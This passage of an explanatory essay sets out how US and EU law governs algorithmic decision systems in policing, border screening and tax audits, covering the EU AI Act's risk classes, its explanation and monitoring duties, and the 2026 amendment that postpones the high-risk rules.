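American taxpayers have fairly strong rights after an audit. The IRS must explain what it wants to change, and a taxpayer can appeal within the agency and then go to the Tax Court before paying. Their right to learn why the agency chose them is much weaker, because federal law lets it keep its selection formulas secret. The secrecy protects the formulas from tax cheats, but it also kept outsiders from finding the racial disparity until the agency gave researchers its data.

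A White House memorandum from April 2025 requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI, keep it under human oversight and provide a way to appeal, though it allows some waivers. It doesn't bind city police departments.

The most detailed rules are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act. It bans some uses, puts heavy duties on others that it calls high-risk, and leaves most alone. Like the Pentagon's directive, it sorts systems by what they do, so it makes little difference whether developers used reinforcement learning. The systems in the cases so far would probably fall into these classes:

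| Use | Status under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Weapons and other purely military systems | Outside the Act |
| Predicting a person's crimes solely from profiling or personality | Banned since February 2025 |
| Assessing a person's risk of offending partly on other evidence | High-risk |
| Ranking districts for patrols | Probably neither banned nor high-risk |
| Screening arriving travelers for a health risk | Probably high-risk |
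| Selecting tax returns for audit | Mostly not high-risk |

Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies only when three conditions all hold, including that the prediction concerns a natural person and rests solely on profiling or personality traits. PredPol made predictions about places, so the ban would not have covered it.

The treatment of tax agencies is harder to defend. *Recital 59 High-risk AI systems in law enforcement* (ai-act-law.eu) excludes systems for "administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities" from the high-risk law enforcement class. Rizzo and Hassan (2024) argue that this exposes taxpayers to significant risks of harm. The American findings support their argument, since a lawful, race-blind system produced a large disparity that nobody outside the agency could see. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused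 tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring model. A similar system might now count as high-risk, but only because the Act has a separate category for public benefits.

For high-risk systems, the Act requires risk management, records of operation, and human overseers who understand the system and can override it. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use one. Article 15 addresses the feedback problem in the urn example by requiring developers of systems that continue to learn in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs become the input for later decisions. Providers must also keep monitoring their systems after sale, although a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu exempts the sensitive operational data of police forces. This gap is unfortunate because a feedback loop would show up in those data.

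Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in decisions that are based on it and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It gives them no right to have the decision reversed, so they still need the ordinary courts for that. A police force could also satisfy it with a true but unhelpful answer, such as that the software flagged someone because of earlier stops.

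Few of these duties apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as policing and border control. Systems already in service by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such changes. The right to an explanation probably has little effect before December 2027, since it depends on the high-risk classification.

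The delay happened mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of such systems and that the amendment only bought time. People who think the Act demands too little of police and tax agencies could also complain that the amendment only bought time.

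One useful change in the amendment lets those who build or use AI systems process sensitive data such as race where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, and extends this permission beyond high-risk systems. A European tax office could therefore check its audits for the kind of disparity that Elzayn and colleagues found, although the amendment does not require it to.

Until the high-risk rules apply, Europeans depend mostly on data protection law. It generally forbids fully automated decisions with serious effects, unless a law or contract allows them or the person consents, and it entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions. Governments can restrict these rights for tax collection and policing. An agency can also avoid much of the rule by having an official approve each case, and the law sets no minimum time for that review.
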